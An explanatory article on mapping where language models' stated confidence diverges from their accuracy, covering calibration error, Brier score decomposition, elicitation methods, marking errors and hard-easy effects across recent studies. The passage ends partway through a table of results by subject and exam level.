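# Finding the questions on which an AI model's stated confidence is reliably wrong

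## What a map of miscalibration shows and why an average hides it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce fluent answers whether or not those answers are right. A user can ask a model how sure it is, and it will reply with a number ("80%") or words ("fairly sure"). This is the model's stated confidence, also called self-reported or verbalized confidence, and it is useful only if it tracks accuracy. A pharmacist who double-checks answers given at 60% confidence but acts on those given at 95% needs about 95% of the second group to be right. Statisticians call this agreement between confidence and accuracy calibration. The idea long predates large language models. The meteorologist Glenn Brier published a score for probability forecasts in 1950, and rain forecasts are still the textbook examples.

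A model can be well calibrated on average but badly miscalibrated on particular kinds of question. A miscalibration map shows where this happens by giving the gap between confidence and accuracy, either for each region in a list or as a function over all possible inputs. A region is a set of inputs that share a property, such as being about drug interactions, or that lie close together in a numerical representation of the text. Much of the literature calls regions slices, groups or subgroups.

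### Stated confidence and token probability

Besides asking a model how confident it is, researchers can calculate a confidence figure from the probabilities it computes as it writes. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability the model assigned to that text, called the token probability. Reading it requires access to the model's numerical outputs. On a multiple-choice question, it is usually the probability of the chosen letter. For longer answers, the product shrinks with every added token, so researchers often take its T-th root, where T is the number of tokens.

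*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model may have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. Chatbot users see only the text, so they rely on stated confidence. Many of the most detailed studies of regions use token probabilities instead, and a finding about one measure needs a separate test before it can be applied to the other.

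### The confidence gap and the calibration error

The simplest measure is the confidence gap, which is average confidence minus accuracy on a set of answers. A positive gap means overconfidence, and a negative gap means underconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) computed this gap for eleven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, by asking for a probability with every answer. Across all question sets, the models' average confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%, a gap of +9 points. The gap varies among newer models. In the audit *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), the answers to which an OpenAI model gave a confidence of 90 to 100 averaged about 98% confidence and about 82% accuracy. The Anthropic model was close to calibrated in the audit's clean condition and mildly overconfident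 in its buried-evidence condition.

An overall gap can be near zero for a bad reason, because overconfidence among the high numbers may offset underconfidence among the low ones. The expected calibration error, or ECE, guards against that. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), finds the gap in each bin, drops its sign, and averages over the bins in proportion to how many answers each holds:

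ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here bin m holds nₘ of the N answers. An ECE of 0.05 means that confidence and accuracy differ by five percentage points on average. Public documents often omit even this figure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports on nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration.

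Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, which is why Michael and colleagues report overconfidence separately. It also prevents errors from canceling out between bins, but not within them. Within each bin, ECE averages the errors before taking the absolute value, so overconfidence on some answers can offset underconfidence on others with similar stated confidence.

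### A thousand questions about medicines

In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions about medicines and states 80% confidence in each answer. Half of the questions ask whether two drugs interact, and half ask for a drug's name, such as the generic name of a branded drug. The model answers 350 of the 500 interaction questions correctly and 450 of the 500 name questions.

| Questions | Answers | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Confidence gap | ECE |
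|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions | 500 | 80% | 70% | +10 points | 0.10 |
| Drug names | 500 | 80% | 90% | −10 points | 0.10 |
| All | 1,000 | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0 |

All 1,000 answers fall into one bin, where confidence equals accuracy exactly, so the model has a perfect ECE of zero. But a pharmacist who asks it only about interactions will get three wrong answers out of ten when she expected two.

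The result also depends on the mix of questions. If four in five questions concerned interactions, accuracy would fall to 74% and the overall gap would be +6 points, even with the same model. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) makes the general point that calibration is a property of a confidence measure and a set of questions together, not just of the measure. It also notes that any model can reach zero calibration error by always stating its own average accuracy, as the invented model does. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) traces the point to the statisticians DeGroot and Fienberg, who in 1983 separated calibration from refinement, which is roughly how well a forecast tells one case from another.

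Real models favor a few numbers when they state their confidence. In LifeEval, one of the tests Michael and colleagues ran, a model guesses a person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is correct to within a certain number of years. The six ordinary chat models gave round numbers in 91% of their answers. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did so in 61%. When a model gives many different questions a confidence of exactly 80% or 90%, errors can easily cancel within a bin.

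### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score reflects the difference between the two kinds of drug question, but this is visible only when the score is decomposed. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. In the example, each right answer contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each wrong one 0.8² = 0.64, so with 800 right and 200 wrong, the score is 0.16.

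Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, study a division of such scores into three losses. (Their Brier score adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, which doubles the figures when there are only two; the figures here use the single probability of being right.)

The calibration loss compares each confidence level with the accuracy of all the answers given at that level. If 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right, the loss at that level is 0.

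The grouping loss measures how much the real chance of being right varies among answers with the same confidence. That chance is 70% for interaction questions and 90% for name questions, each ten points from the 80%. Squaring either 0.1 difference gives 0.01, so the grouping loss is 0.01.

The irreducible loss is what would remain if the model stated the real chance every time. An event with a 70% chance either happens or doesn't, so the squared error would still average 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. For a 90% chance, it would average 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The mean over the two halves is 0.15, and the three losses add up to 0.16.

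Here, a grouping loss of 0.01 out of 0.16 means that the confidence of every answer is off by ten percentage points. The loss looks negligible because the errors are squared, so someone reading only the loss could easily conclude that there was nothing to map.

The split also depends on every interaction question having the same 70% chance. Suppose that 250 of them had a 60% chance and the other 250 an 80% chance. The Brier score would still be 0.16, but the grouping loss would be 0.015 and the irreducible loss 0.145. Nobody can compute the grouping loss exactly, because the real chances can't be observed. An analyst can compute only the part that a given set of regions reveals, which Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove is a lower bound. In their example, a classifier's cases at a score of 0.7 divide into one region with a true rate of 0.6 and another with 0.8, and there may be further variation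 inside each. An analyst who finds no grouping loss may therefore have drawn the regions in the wrong places.

### The same effect in real models

*Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (Li, Khandelwal and Guu, 2024) is an early demonstration that an average can hide a language model's miscalibration. Li and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects from abstract algebra to virology. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave its chosen answer, rather than asking the model how sure it was. On five subjects combined, the calibration error was 0.02. Each of the five had a higher error on its own, and in virology, the worst, it was 250% higher. Over all 57 subjects, LLaMA-65B, a model that Meta released in 2023, had a lower combined error than it had in most of the individual subjects. Li and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence in some subjects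 cancelling underconfidence in others, and they built a method for correcting confidence subject by subject.

The contrast is probably somewhat smaller than it looks. With fixed bins, the ECE of a combined set can never exceed the weighted average of the ECEs of its parts, because errors in opposite directions can cancel when the parts are combined. Small samples also inflate ECE. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that binned ECE comes out above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) explains that having fewer answers per bin makes the measured accuracy noisier, which raises the estimate. If ten answers each have an 80% chance of being right, their measured accuracy will differ from 80% by about ten points on average. With a hundred such answers, the average difference is about three points.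 A single MMLU subject has far fewer questions than the whole test, so part of its extra error is noise. Li and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that small samples make their MMLU curves jagged, and report the same finding on XNLI, a test of textual inference with larger samples. The signed confidence gap does not have this upward bias, because chance errors in the two directions average out, which is another reason to map gaps rather than ECEs.

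Later work makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to noise. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, examined token probabilities in twelve base models (models without the later training that turns them into assistants) on four benchmarks, giving 48 model-benchmark pairs. In 18 pairs, the calibration error of the worst region exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06, and that region held on average 41% of the test questions. Some models, though, were overconfident to much the same degree everywhere, so for them an average hides little.

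In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) used a third kind of confidence, the agreement among several answers to the same question. They asked the small model Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people. Confidence was close to accuracy over the whole set, but the match varied by nationality. It was satisfactory for Americans and the French and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

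Michael and colleagues again provide the clearest of these results for stated confidence. The models they tested tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles from the law school admission test and when judging whether a given answer was fabricated. The models were underconfident on science trivia and SAT reading questions, except for one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The average gap of +9 points therefore combines overconfidence on some question sets with underconfidence on others. The regions here are whole question sets that the researchers chose beforehand, so the result doesn't show how much the gap varies within each set.

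### Weakness, overconfidence and single mistakes

A miscalibration map shows where a model's stated confidence differs from its accuracy, which may not be where it makes the most errors. Suppose the invented model also takes questions about rare veterinary drugs, states 40% confidence on them, and gets 40% right. It is often wrong on these questions, but it is not miscalibrated, and a user can tell from the stated confidence to expect many errors. On the drug-name questions, only one answer in ten is wrong, yet the gap is −10 points, and a reviewer who trusts the stated 80% will spend more time checking the answers than they need. A search for high error rates would find the veterinary questions and miss the drug-name questions.

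LifeEval shows both low accuracy and overconfidence, and makes it possible to separate them. When a guess at someone's age at death has to fall within one year, even the best possible guess will usually miss, so the low accuracy comes mostly from the task. The models' actual chance of success on these questions was 9.6%, but they stated 34.2%. The difficulty of the task doesn't explain that gap of nearly 25 points, since a model could have stated 10%.

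A well-calibrated model that gives 100 answers at 95% confidence should get about five wrong, so a single confident mistake does not show that it is miscalibrated. Fifteen wrong answers would be evidence of overconfidence. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, made this point about earlier research on image and text classifiers, which searched for errors above a fixed level of confidence, typically 65%. They argued that if errors occur at the rate the confidence implies, finding them shows only that the classifier performs as expected.

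A related mistake is to look at the model's confidence only on the answers it got wrong. Matta and colleagues show that this set always looks miscalibrated, because its accuracy is zero by construction. In the drug example, the 200 wrong answers have a gap of +80 points and the 800 right ones a gap of −20, and neither number helps anyone decide which new answers to trust. Regions have to be defined by features an observer can see before marking the answer, such as the question's topic or wording.

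The statistician Philip Dawid sets a similar condition for forecasters. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), he imagines a place where it rains every second day and a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain. Over the year, the forecasts are calibrated. But on the odd-numbered days, a subset chosen without using the weather, it rains every time and the forecast is still 50%.

### Why one question has no observable chance

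An ideal map would give a confidence gap for every question, but this is impossible because a single answer is either right or wrong. At a stated confidence of 80%, the gap is −20 points if the answer is right and +80 if it is wrong, however reliable the model is on similar questions.

The reference class problem is that a single case belongs to many groups with different rates, and nothing in the data identifies one group as the right one. Dawid illustrates it with a man called Sam, who wants to know his risk of dying in the next twelve months. A statistician can find people of Sam's age, sex and smoking habits and report what share of them died within a year. Adding diet and exercise gives a different rate from a smaller group. Each further detail shrinks the group until it contains only Sam, who will either die or not. The same problem arises with a question about whether a certain blood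 thinner interacts with a certain painkiller. It can be grouped with questions about interactions, questions about blood thinners or short questions, and the model may have a different accuracy on each group.

Asking the model the same question a hundred times does not solve this problem. The answers may vary, because a model's word choice is partly random, and someone who knows the correct answer can count how many are right. But that count describes how random the model's output is on one question, and a model that gives the same wrong answer every time is perfectly consistent. Matta and colleagues stress that treating an answer's frequency as the model's degree of belief in it requires a separate assumption, which researchers usually leave unstated.

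*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) proves a mathematical limit as well. It gives a lower bound on the width of intervals meant to contain the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, given everything recorded about a case, when nothing is assumed about how the data arose. Learning about a single case therefore requires using other cases and making some assumption about which ones are alike.

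Grouping questions into regions makes that assumption explicit, but the gap then describes only the region as a whole. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) points out that calibrating risk scores within a group of people fixes what a score means on average in that group, but does not give the probability for any one member. Multicalibration requires calibration in many overlapping regions at once, which gives finer groups but still only averages. So with a gap of +10 points on interaction questions, the model may still be nearly always right about some interactions and mostly wrong about others.

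Narrower regions would separate these, but each would contain fewer answers. With 500 interaction questions and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error of the measured gap is about two points, but with 20 questions it is about ten points, as large as the gap.

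## Collecting the model's confidence and marking its answers

The gap for any region comes from a table that lists each question with the model's answer, its stated confidence and whether the answer was right. Filling in the table takes a series of small decisions, several of which can create or hide a gap of ten points or more.

### Which questions to ask

The safest source of questions is a random sample of those people actually ask the model, because the overall gap between confidence and accuracy depends on the mix of questions. Rare topics may need extra questions, and how many depends on the size of the gap the auditor hopes to detect. These extra questions don't distort the results within a topic, but the auditor needs to weight them back to their natural share before computing an overall figure.

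Selecting questions by whether the model answered them correctly distorts the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on samples in which neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65%. Such samples are reasonable for comparing ways of asking for confidence, but the absolute gaps no longer describe ordinary use. A model that states 90% confidence on every question and gets 90% right would look overconfident by 25 points if right answers were discarded until they made up 65% of the sample.

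The format of the question matters about as much. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) asked nine models the same factual questions twice, once without answer options and once with four. On SimpleQA, a set of short, hard questions, GPT-4o got 35% right without options, with a calibration error of 0.45. With options, it got 73% right and the error fell to 0.04. Multiple-choice tests are the easiest to mark, but relying on them could miss nearly all the overconfidence that the same model shows in conversation.

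### Asking for a number

The simplest method is to ask the model for a percentage. This takes a few extra words and works with any chatbot. Its most common failure is that the replies cluster near the top of the scale. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models and found that each model's three most common numbers made up at least 78% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and was right on 85% of those questions.

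Bunching makes a model look overconfident, and it also affects comparisons between regions. If a model says 95% everywhere, the gap in each region is 95 minus the accuracy there, so the map shows only how error rates differ. An auditor should check how much the reported confidence varies before interpreting regional differences.

Dai and Wang found that asking for confidence on a scale of 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100 separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better for every model they tested. On their measure of this separation, where 1 means that confidence captures all the available information, GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.74 to 0.79. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 did not spread out the replies, which stayed near the top.

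Verbal labels avoid the problem of a model favoring certain numbers, but researchers have to convert the labels into probabilities. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) includes a range beside each of ten labels in its prompt, so that "Likely" means 0.6 to 0.7. Other researchers assign the values afterwards. If an analyst decides that "somewhat high" means 0.75 rather than 0.67, the gap between confidence and accuracy on those answers grows by eight points, even though the model's output is the same.

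A more demanding method asks the model for a probability for every possible answer, adding up to 100%. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) adds a "None of the above" entry for questions whose possible answers can't all be listed. On open-ended questions, GPT-4.1's calibration error was 0.28 with a single number, 0.19 when it gave its two best guesses with a probability for each, and 0.10 with the full distribution. The error probably fell because the model had to consider alternatives to its first answer. The method suits questions with few plausible answers. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) notes that on OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, the small model Qwen3-4B did worse with a distribution than with a single number.

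Researchers disagree about how much a model's stated confidence depends on the wording of the request. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five Qwen2.5 models to express confidence as a number, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. The three measures barely agreed, with rank correlations between −0.07 and 0.25 (1 would mean the same ordering of questions). In the answer-or-pass format, a right answer gained one point, a wrong answer lost two and a pass scored zero, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

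*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found less sensitivity to the prompt. On four sets of factual questions, its robustness score for stated confidence averaged 0.91 when the wording of the confidence question changed, though models of 32 billion parameters or fewer scored lower. The two results are compatible because Ghosh and colleagues changed the whole format and used models of at most 7 billion parameters. Also, 87% of those models' numerical replies were 90 or higher, which leaves little variation for a correlation to detect. Using two wordings is still an easy precaution, and a regional gap that appears under only one of them is probably caused by the prompt.

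Some replies contain no readable number. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) recorded how often a program could extract one. Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence on 0.2% of movie-review classifications with one phrasing of the original question, and on at least 94% with each of three other phrasings. If the unreadable rows are dropped, the gap describes only the questions on which the model gave a readable confidence, so the share of readable replies belongs in the map beside each region's gap. Karmakar and Chatterjee left out any combination of model, test and phrasing where that share fell below 80%.

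### Before or after the answer, and whose answer

A model can state its confidence before or after it answers a question. *CALIBER* (2026) explains that confidence stated beforehand estimates the chance that the model will solve the question, while confidence stated afterwards estimates the chance that one particular answer is right. A system that decides whether to pass a question to a person before trying to answer it needs the earlier estimate, while a pharmacist reading a finished answer needs the later one.

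Asking a model for its confidence after it answers usually works better than asking before. In Kale's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a calibration error of 0.19 on mathematics when asked beforehand and 0.11 when asked afterwards. It rated a problem it solved above one it failed only half the time when asked beforehand, which is no better than guessing, and 79% of the time when asked afterwards. On factual questions, where working through the problem reveals less, its calibration error hardly changed (0.07 before, 0.08 after).

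In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) isolated a problem with asking a model for its confidence after it has answered. They showed six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Each answer was tested both in the model's own turn of the conversation, as if the model had just given it, and in the user's message. They did this for all four options of each MMLU question, with three ways of asking.

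The models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own turn, as if they had written it, than when it appeared in the user's turn. The average difference was 18 points for percentages, 27 for verbal labels and 16 for a true-or-false check, which uses the probability the model gives to the word "true". For GPT-5.2, the differences were 11, 22 and 8 points, in the same order. Exactly one of the four options is right, so the confidences should add up to 100%. Depending on the way of asking, the average total was about 198% to 315% with the answers in the model's turn and about 135% to 243% with them in the user's turn.

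Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the answer as the user's, which lowered calibration error in nearly all their tests. Part of that improvement comes from having the model rate all four options. Three quarters of those answers are wrong, so almost anything that lowers confidence will improve calibration. The effect persisted on open-ended questions, though it was smaller for most models. The two prompts also differ slightly in wording ("your answer" against "the answer"), so the answer's position in the conversation may not account for the whole effect.

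To get the best available confidence estimate, an auditor should ask in a fresh conversation and attribute the answer to someone else. If the aim is to measure the confidence users see, the auditor should ask in the same conversation, as users do. A correction fitted to confidence reports collected one way may be off by ten points or more on reports collected the other way.

### Signals to record beside it

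Stated confidence is easier to interpret alongside other measures taken on the same rows. Token probability takes the least extra work to collect, where the provider exposes it, but it can be calculated in more than one way. Suppose a model about to answer a multiple-choice question gives "B" a probability of 0.30, the other letters 0.10 together, and words such as "The" the remaining 0.60. Its raw confidence in B is 0.30, but its confidence among the letters alone is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Karmakar and Chatterjee calculated both for 125 combinations of model, test and phrasing, and the calibration error differed by 0.15 on average. In the most extreme case, it was 0.89 by one definition and 0.07 by the other.

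An audit published in May 2026 is the most direct comparison of stated confidence and token probability. Its main results cover five open chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 questions from each of five tests, under five phrasings, and then stated a probability between 0 and 1 in a follow-up message. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, every model's stated confidence was far higher than both its accuracy and its token probability.

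| Model | Accuracy on MMLU-Pro | Stated confidence minus accuracy | Stated confidence minus token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23% | +60 points | +60 points |
| Phi-4-mini | 29% | +61 points | +47 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 26% | +67 points | +34 points |
| Mistral-7B | 28% | +71 points | +49 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 16% | +78 points | +25 points |

Subtracting the last column from the one before it gives the gap in token probability. This gap was near zero for Llama-3.2-3B, so almost all of its overconfidence was in its stated confidence. For Gemma-3-4B, token probability was also about 50 points too high. A map based on token probability would have shown little overconfidence in Llama and a great deal in Gemma, but the stated numbers would have misled users of both models.

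The result held when the auditors asked for a percentage instead, although Llama's gap fell to 32 points, measured on the only phrasing that still gave enough readable replies. It did not hold on the four easier tests, where stated confidence sometimes had the larger calibration error and sometimes the smaller.

Measuring agreement among repeated answers requires paying for extra runs but doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. Ghosh and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and compared agreement with recalibrated stated confidence on 842 questions. Agreement had a higher calibration error (0.07 against 0.04) but about twice the resolution, which measures how much accuracy varies across confidence levels. Stated confidence had the lower error because it stayed close to the average accuracy of 28%. Agreement can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

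The near-perfect result for repeated sampling in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) depends on having the answer key. Ten samples from the small model Gemma 3 4B separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing, but the signal used was the number of correct samples. The fairer comparison in the same study is between stated confidence, which scored 0.55 and was at its maximum on 98% of questions, and the spread of the model's probabilities over the first word of its reply, which scored 0.70.

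The true-or-false check falls between the other methods because it involves asking the model a question, as stated confidence does, but reads the reply as a probability. This avoids the problem of models favoring certain numbers. In tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the check had a lower calibration error than stated percentages for all six chat models when they judged answers in their own turn.

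### What the stated number is

A model writes "90%" the way it writes any other text, and nothing in that process forces the number to match the probability of the answer or the model's record on similar questions. Training can make them agree, and in some models they agree fairly well. Recent work on small open models has looked for where they differ, leaving aside any incentive a model might have to misreport.

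Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, fitted two probes to a model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Each probe is a weighted sum of those numbers. The first predicted how often the model would solve a problem in 50 attempts. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with grouped accuracy, even though the prompt had not mentioned confidence. The second predicted the confidence the model would state when asked only for a rating.

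The weights of each probe define a direction in the space of activations. The two directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer (identical directions have a similarity of 1 and perpendicular ones 0). They should have been similar if the model simply derived its stated confidence from the accuracy signal.

Two directions picked at random in such a large space are also nearly perpendicular, and many different probes can fit the same data. Miao and Ungar therefore extracted ten directions for each signal and measured the angles between the two sets. The average angle was 76 to 80 degrees, depending on the layer, compared with about 79 for random sets, so the signals overlapped hardly more than unrelated ones would. Readings along perpendicular directions can still be correlated, however, so stated confidence may still contain information about accuracy.

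The prompt also affected the relationship between confidence and accuracy in the model's activations. When the model only had to rate its chances of solving the problem, the direction separating high from low confidence was weakly aligned with the direction separating high from low accuracy, with a similarity of up to +0.26. When it had to rate its chances and then solve the problem, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar attribute this drop to interference from reasoning. But they recorded the activations before the model had written anything, so the instruction to solve the problem was apparently enough to cause it. This is a reason for auditors to ask for the answer and the confidence in separate messages.

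These geometric figures come from Qwen2.5-7B-Base. Miao and Ungar report the same separation in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and say that larger models remain untested. Kale found part of the same pattern in five open models of up to 32 billion parameters, where probes on the activations separated right from wrong answers better than the models' stated confidence did, although the probes had the advantage of training on marked answers.

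Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced the inflation to particular parts of the network. They took questions that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had answered wrongly with high confidence, and replaced the wrong answer in the conversation with the right one. In some cases this reduced the model's tendency to state high confidence, when it should have increased it. By comparing the two runs, they identified the components that pushed the model towards high confidence in the wrong answer. Most were in the middle and later layers, and in each model they were largely the same across three sets of questions. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, removed 74 to 79% of the tendency to state high confidence.

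Adjusting ten of these components while the model stated its confidence lowered Qwen's calibration error from 0.49 to 0.11 on PopQA, a set of factual questions. A check on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave a similar result. Calibration error alone can make such an intervention look better than it is. In the Llama model, overwriting the components entirely gave a lower calibration error than a milder adjustment (0.02 against 0.06) but a worse Brier score (0.161 against 0.146). Overwriting had probably made the stated confidence more uniform and less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Nobody has yet shown that the same components play this role in the much larger commercial models.

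### Marking the answers

Marking errors distort the measured confidence gap. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on questions in some region and is right 90% of the time, but the marker rejects 5% of the right answers, perhaps because they use an unexpected synonym. The measured accuracy is then 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%, which gives a gap of +4.5 points even though the model is perfectly calibrated in that region.

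Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general formula for a marker that accepts a share s of right answers and rejects a share t of wrong ones:

measured accuracy = true accuracy × s + (1 − true accuracy) × (1 − t)

The false gap depends on how hard the region is, as three perfectly calibrated regions show.

| Stated confidence and true accuracy | Gap if the marker rejects 5% of right answers | Gap if it also accepts 5% of wrong ones |
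|---|---|---|
| 90% | +4.5 points | +4 points |
| 50% | +2.5 points | 0 |
| 20% | +1 point | −3 points |

A marker that rejects some correct answers and accepts some wrong ones makes a model look overconfident on easy questions and underconfident on hard ones. If the model is actually underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, the marking errors will partly hide this.

Rearranged, the formula gives the true accuracy as (measured accuracy + t − 1) / (s + t − 1), which in the first example is 0.855 / 0.95 = 90%. The auditor has to estimate s and t from answers that people have also marked, and for a map must do this separately in each region. If the marker accepts 97.5% of right answers overall but only 95% in this region, using the overall figure corrects 85.5% to only 87.7%, and about half of the false gap remains. A precise estimate also requires many human-marked answers.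 In one case that Lee and colleagues work out, with a fairly poor marker, it takes about 200 to narrow the uncertainty interval to ten points.

Marking errors do cluster. Ghosh and colleagues had people check 200 of their automatic marks, and 195 were right. In all five errors, the program had rejected a correct answer to a mathematics problem because of its formatting. These answers came from a batch of about 50, so the program understated accuracy in that batch by about ten percentage points, while it made no such errors on the factual questions. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that language models used as markers gave inconsistent verdicts on the same material in different languages, and did worst in languages with little training data. If a map shows overconfidence in those languages, the cause might be errors by the marker rather than overconfidence in the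 model being tested.

The worst failure in the audit by Karmakar and Chatterjee came from a rule that took the model's answer from the start of its reply. One prompt asked the models to think step by step, so replies began with words such as "Let" or "First" instead of the chosen letter. Measured accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a science test, fell from an average of 80% to 14%. Making each model add a final letter to the same reasoning brought measured accuracy back to 81%.

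For free-form answers, comparing words with a reference answer is simple but crude. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) found that scores from this method depended heavily on the cut-off for a match, and that language models used as markers agreed better with people and were less affected by the length of the answer. The marker should be a strong model, because Chhikara found that smaller models often misjudged answers and tended not to label a reply as no answer. Replies that give no answer need their own category, because counting them as confident mistakes would exaggerate the model's overconfidence. On SimpleQA, they made up a third of one model's output.

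People should check a random sample of marks in each region without seeing the stated confidence. If they checked only the confident answers that the marker rejected, their corrections could only raise measured accuracy. This would remove false findings of overconfidence but leave false findings of underconfidence in place.

### Setting data aside

An auditor who tries several prompts, marking rules and groupings will find some striking gaps by luck. To guard against this, the auditor can divide the questions at the start, explore one part freely and keep another untouched for confirmation. Ghosh and colleagues split each set of 500 questions 60/20/20 for fitting, adjusting and final testing. Near-duplicate questions should go into the same part, or chance gaps from the first part will reappear in the confirmation set. Every prompt should also run on the same questions, as in Karmakar and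 Chatterjee's audit, so that differences between prompts can't come from question difficulty.

Fixing a plan in advance helps readers tell planned results from those found after later changes, as Cacioli's study shows. He registered his method for training Gemma 3 4B to state better confidence before collecting any evaluation data, and used a program to confirm that the training and test questions did not overlap. The planned version failed, with the score for separating right from wrong answers falling from 0.55 to 0.51. He then dropped one filter from the training data and got 0.77 on the same test questions. He labels that result exploratory and says it needs replication, because he devised the change after seeing the first version fail.

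## Measuring and correcting regions chosen in advance

Once the answers are marked, an auditor can measure the confidence gap in any region she can name, such as hard questions, questions in Spanish or questions about obscure people. Researchers have found large gaps in several such regions, though whether the gap reflects overconfidence or underconfidence often depends on the model.

### Difficulty

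The best-documented pattern in stated confidence is the hard-easy effect, which is overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. Psychologists described it in people in the 1970s. LifeEval, the age-at-death test that Michael and colleagues gave to eleven models, isolates the effect because it varies the difficulty while keeping the question the same. A guess has to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the real age at death, and US life tables give the true chance that it will. The gap of nearly +25 points described earlier came from the one-year margin. At the twenty-year margin, the models' stated confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%, a gap of −11.5 points that can't be seen in the overall gap of +9 points.

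Michael and colleagues explain the effect as regression to the mean. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, and a change in difficulty affects accuracy more directly than confidence. Between the narrowest and widest margins, the chance of success rose by 82 points but stated confidence rose by only 46. If confidence is about right on average but moves little more than half as far as accuracy, it must be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. This explanation doesn't require a special tendency to exaggerate on hard questions. It doesn't fully account for the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, which Michael and colleagues attribute partly to models being unaware of what they don't know.

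The effect was much weaker in the five reasoning models. Michael and colleagues calculated how many points overconfidence rose for each one-point fall in the best achievable chance of success. A model that ignored difficulty would score about 1. The six chat models averaged 0.73, with Claude Haiku 3 at almost exactly 1, while the reasoning models averaged 0.17 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.05. LifeEval may make the reasoning models look better than they would on exam questions, because its questions state the margin, while a model answering an exam question has to judge the difficulty itself.

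An auditor can also create a hard-easy effect by accident. If she calls a subject hard because the model scored badly on it, her hard group will include subjects where the model was merely unlucky, and even a calibrated model will look overconfident on those subjects. The measure of difficulty should come from a source other than those scores, such as life tables, the level of an exam or an earlier run on different questions.

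### Subject

Exam levels are easy to obtain, but they need to be combined with the subject. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) compared three models from 2024 on physics, chemistry and biology at three levels. These are GPT-4o's results when it stated its confidence along with its answer.

| Level | Physics: accuracy, ECE | Chemistry: accuracy, ECE | Biology: accuracy, ECE |
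|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 72%, 0.21 | 79%, 0.13 | 95%, 0.03 |
| College | 67%, 0.25 | 59%, 0.31 | 96%, 0.04 |
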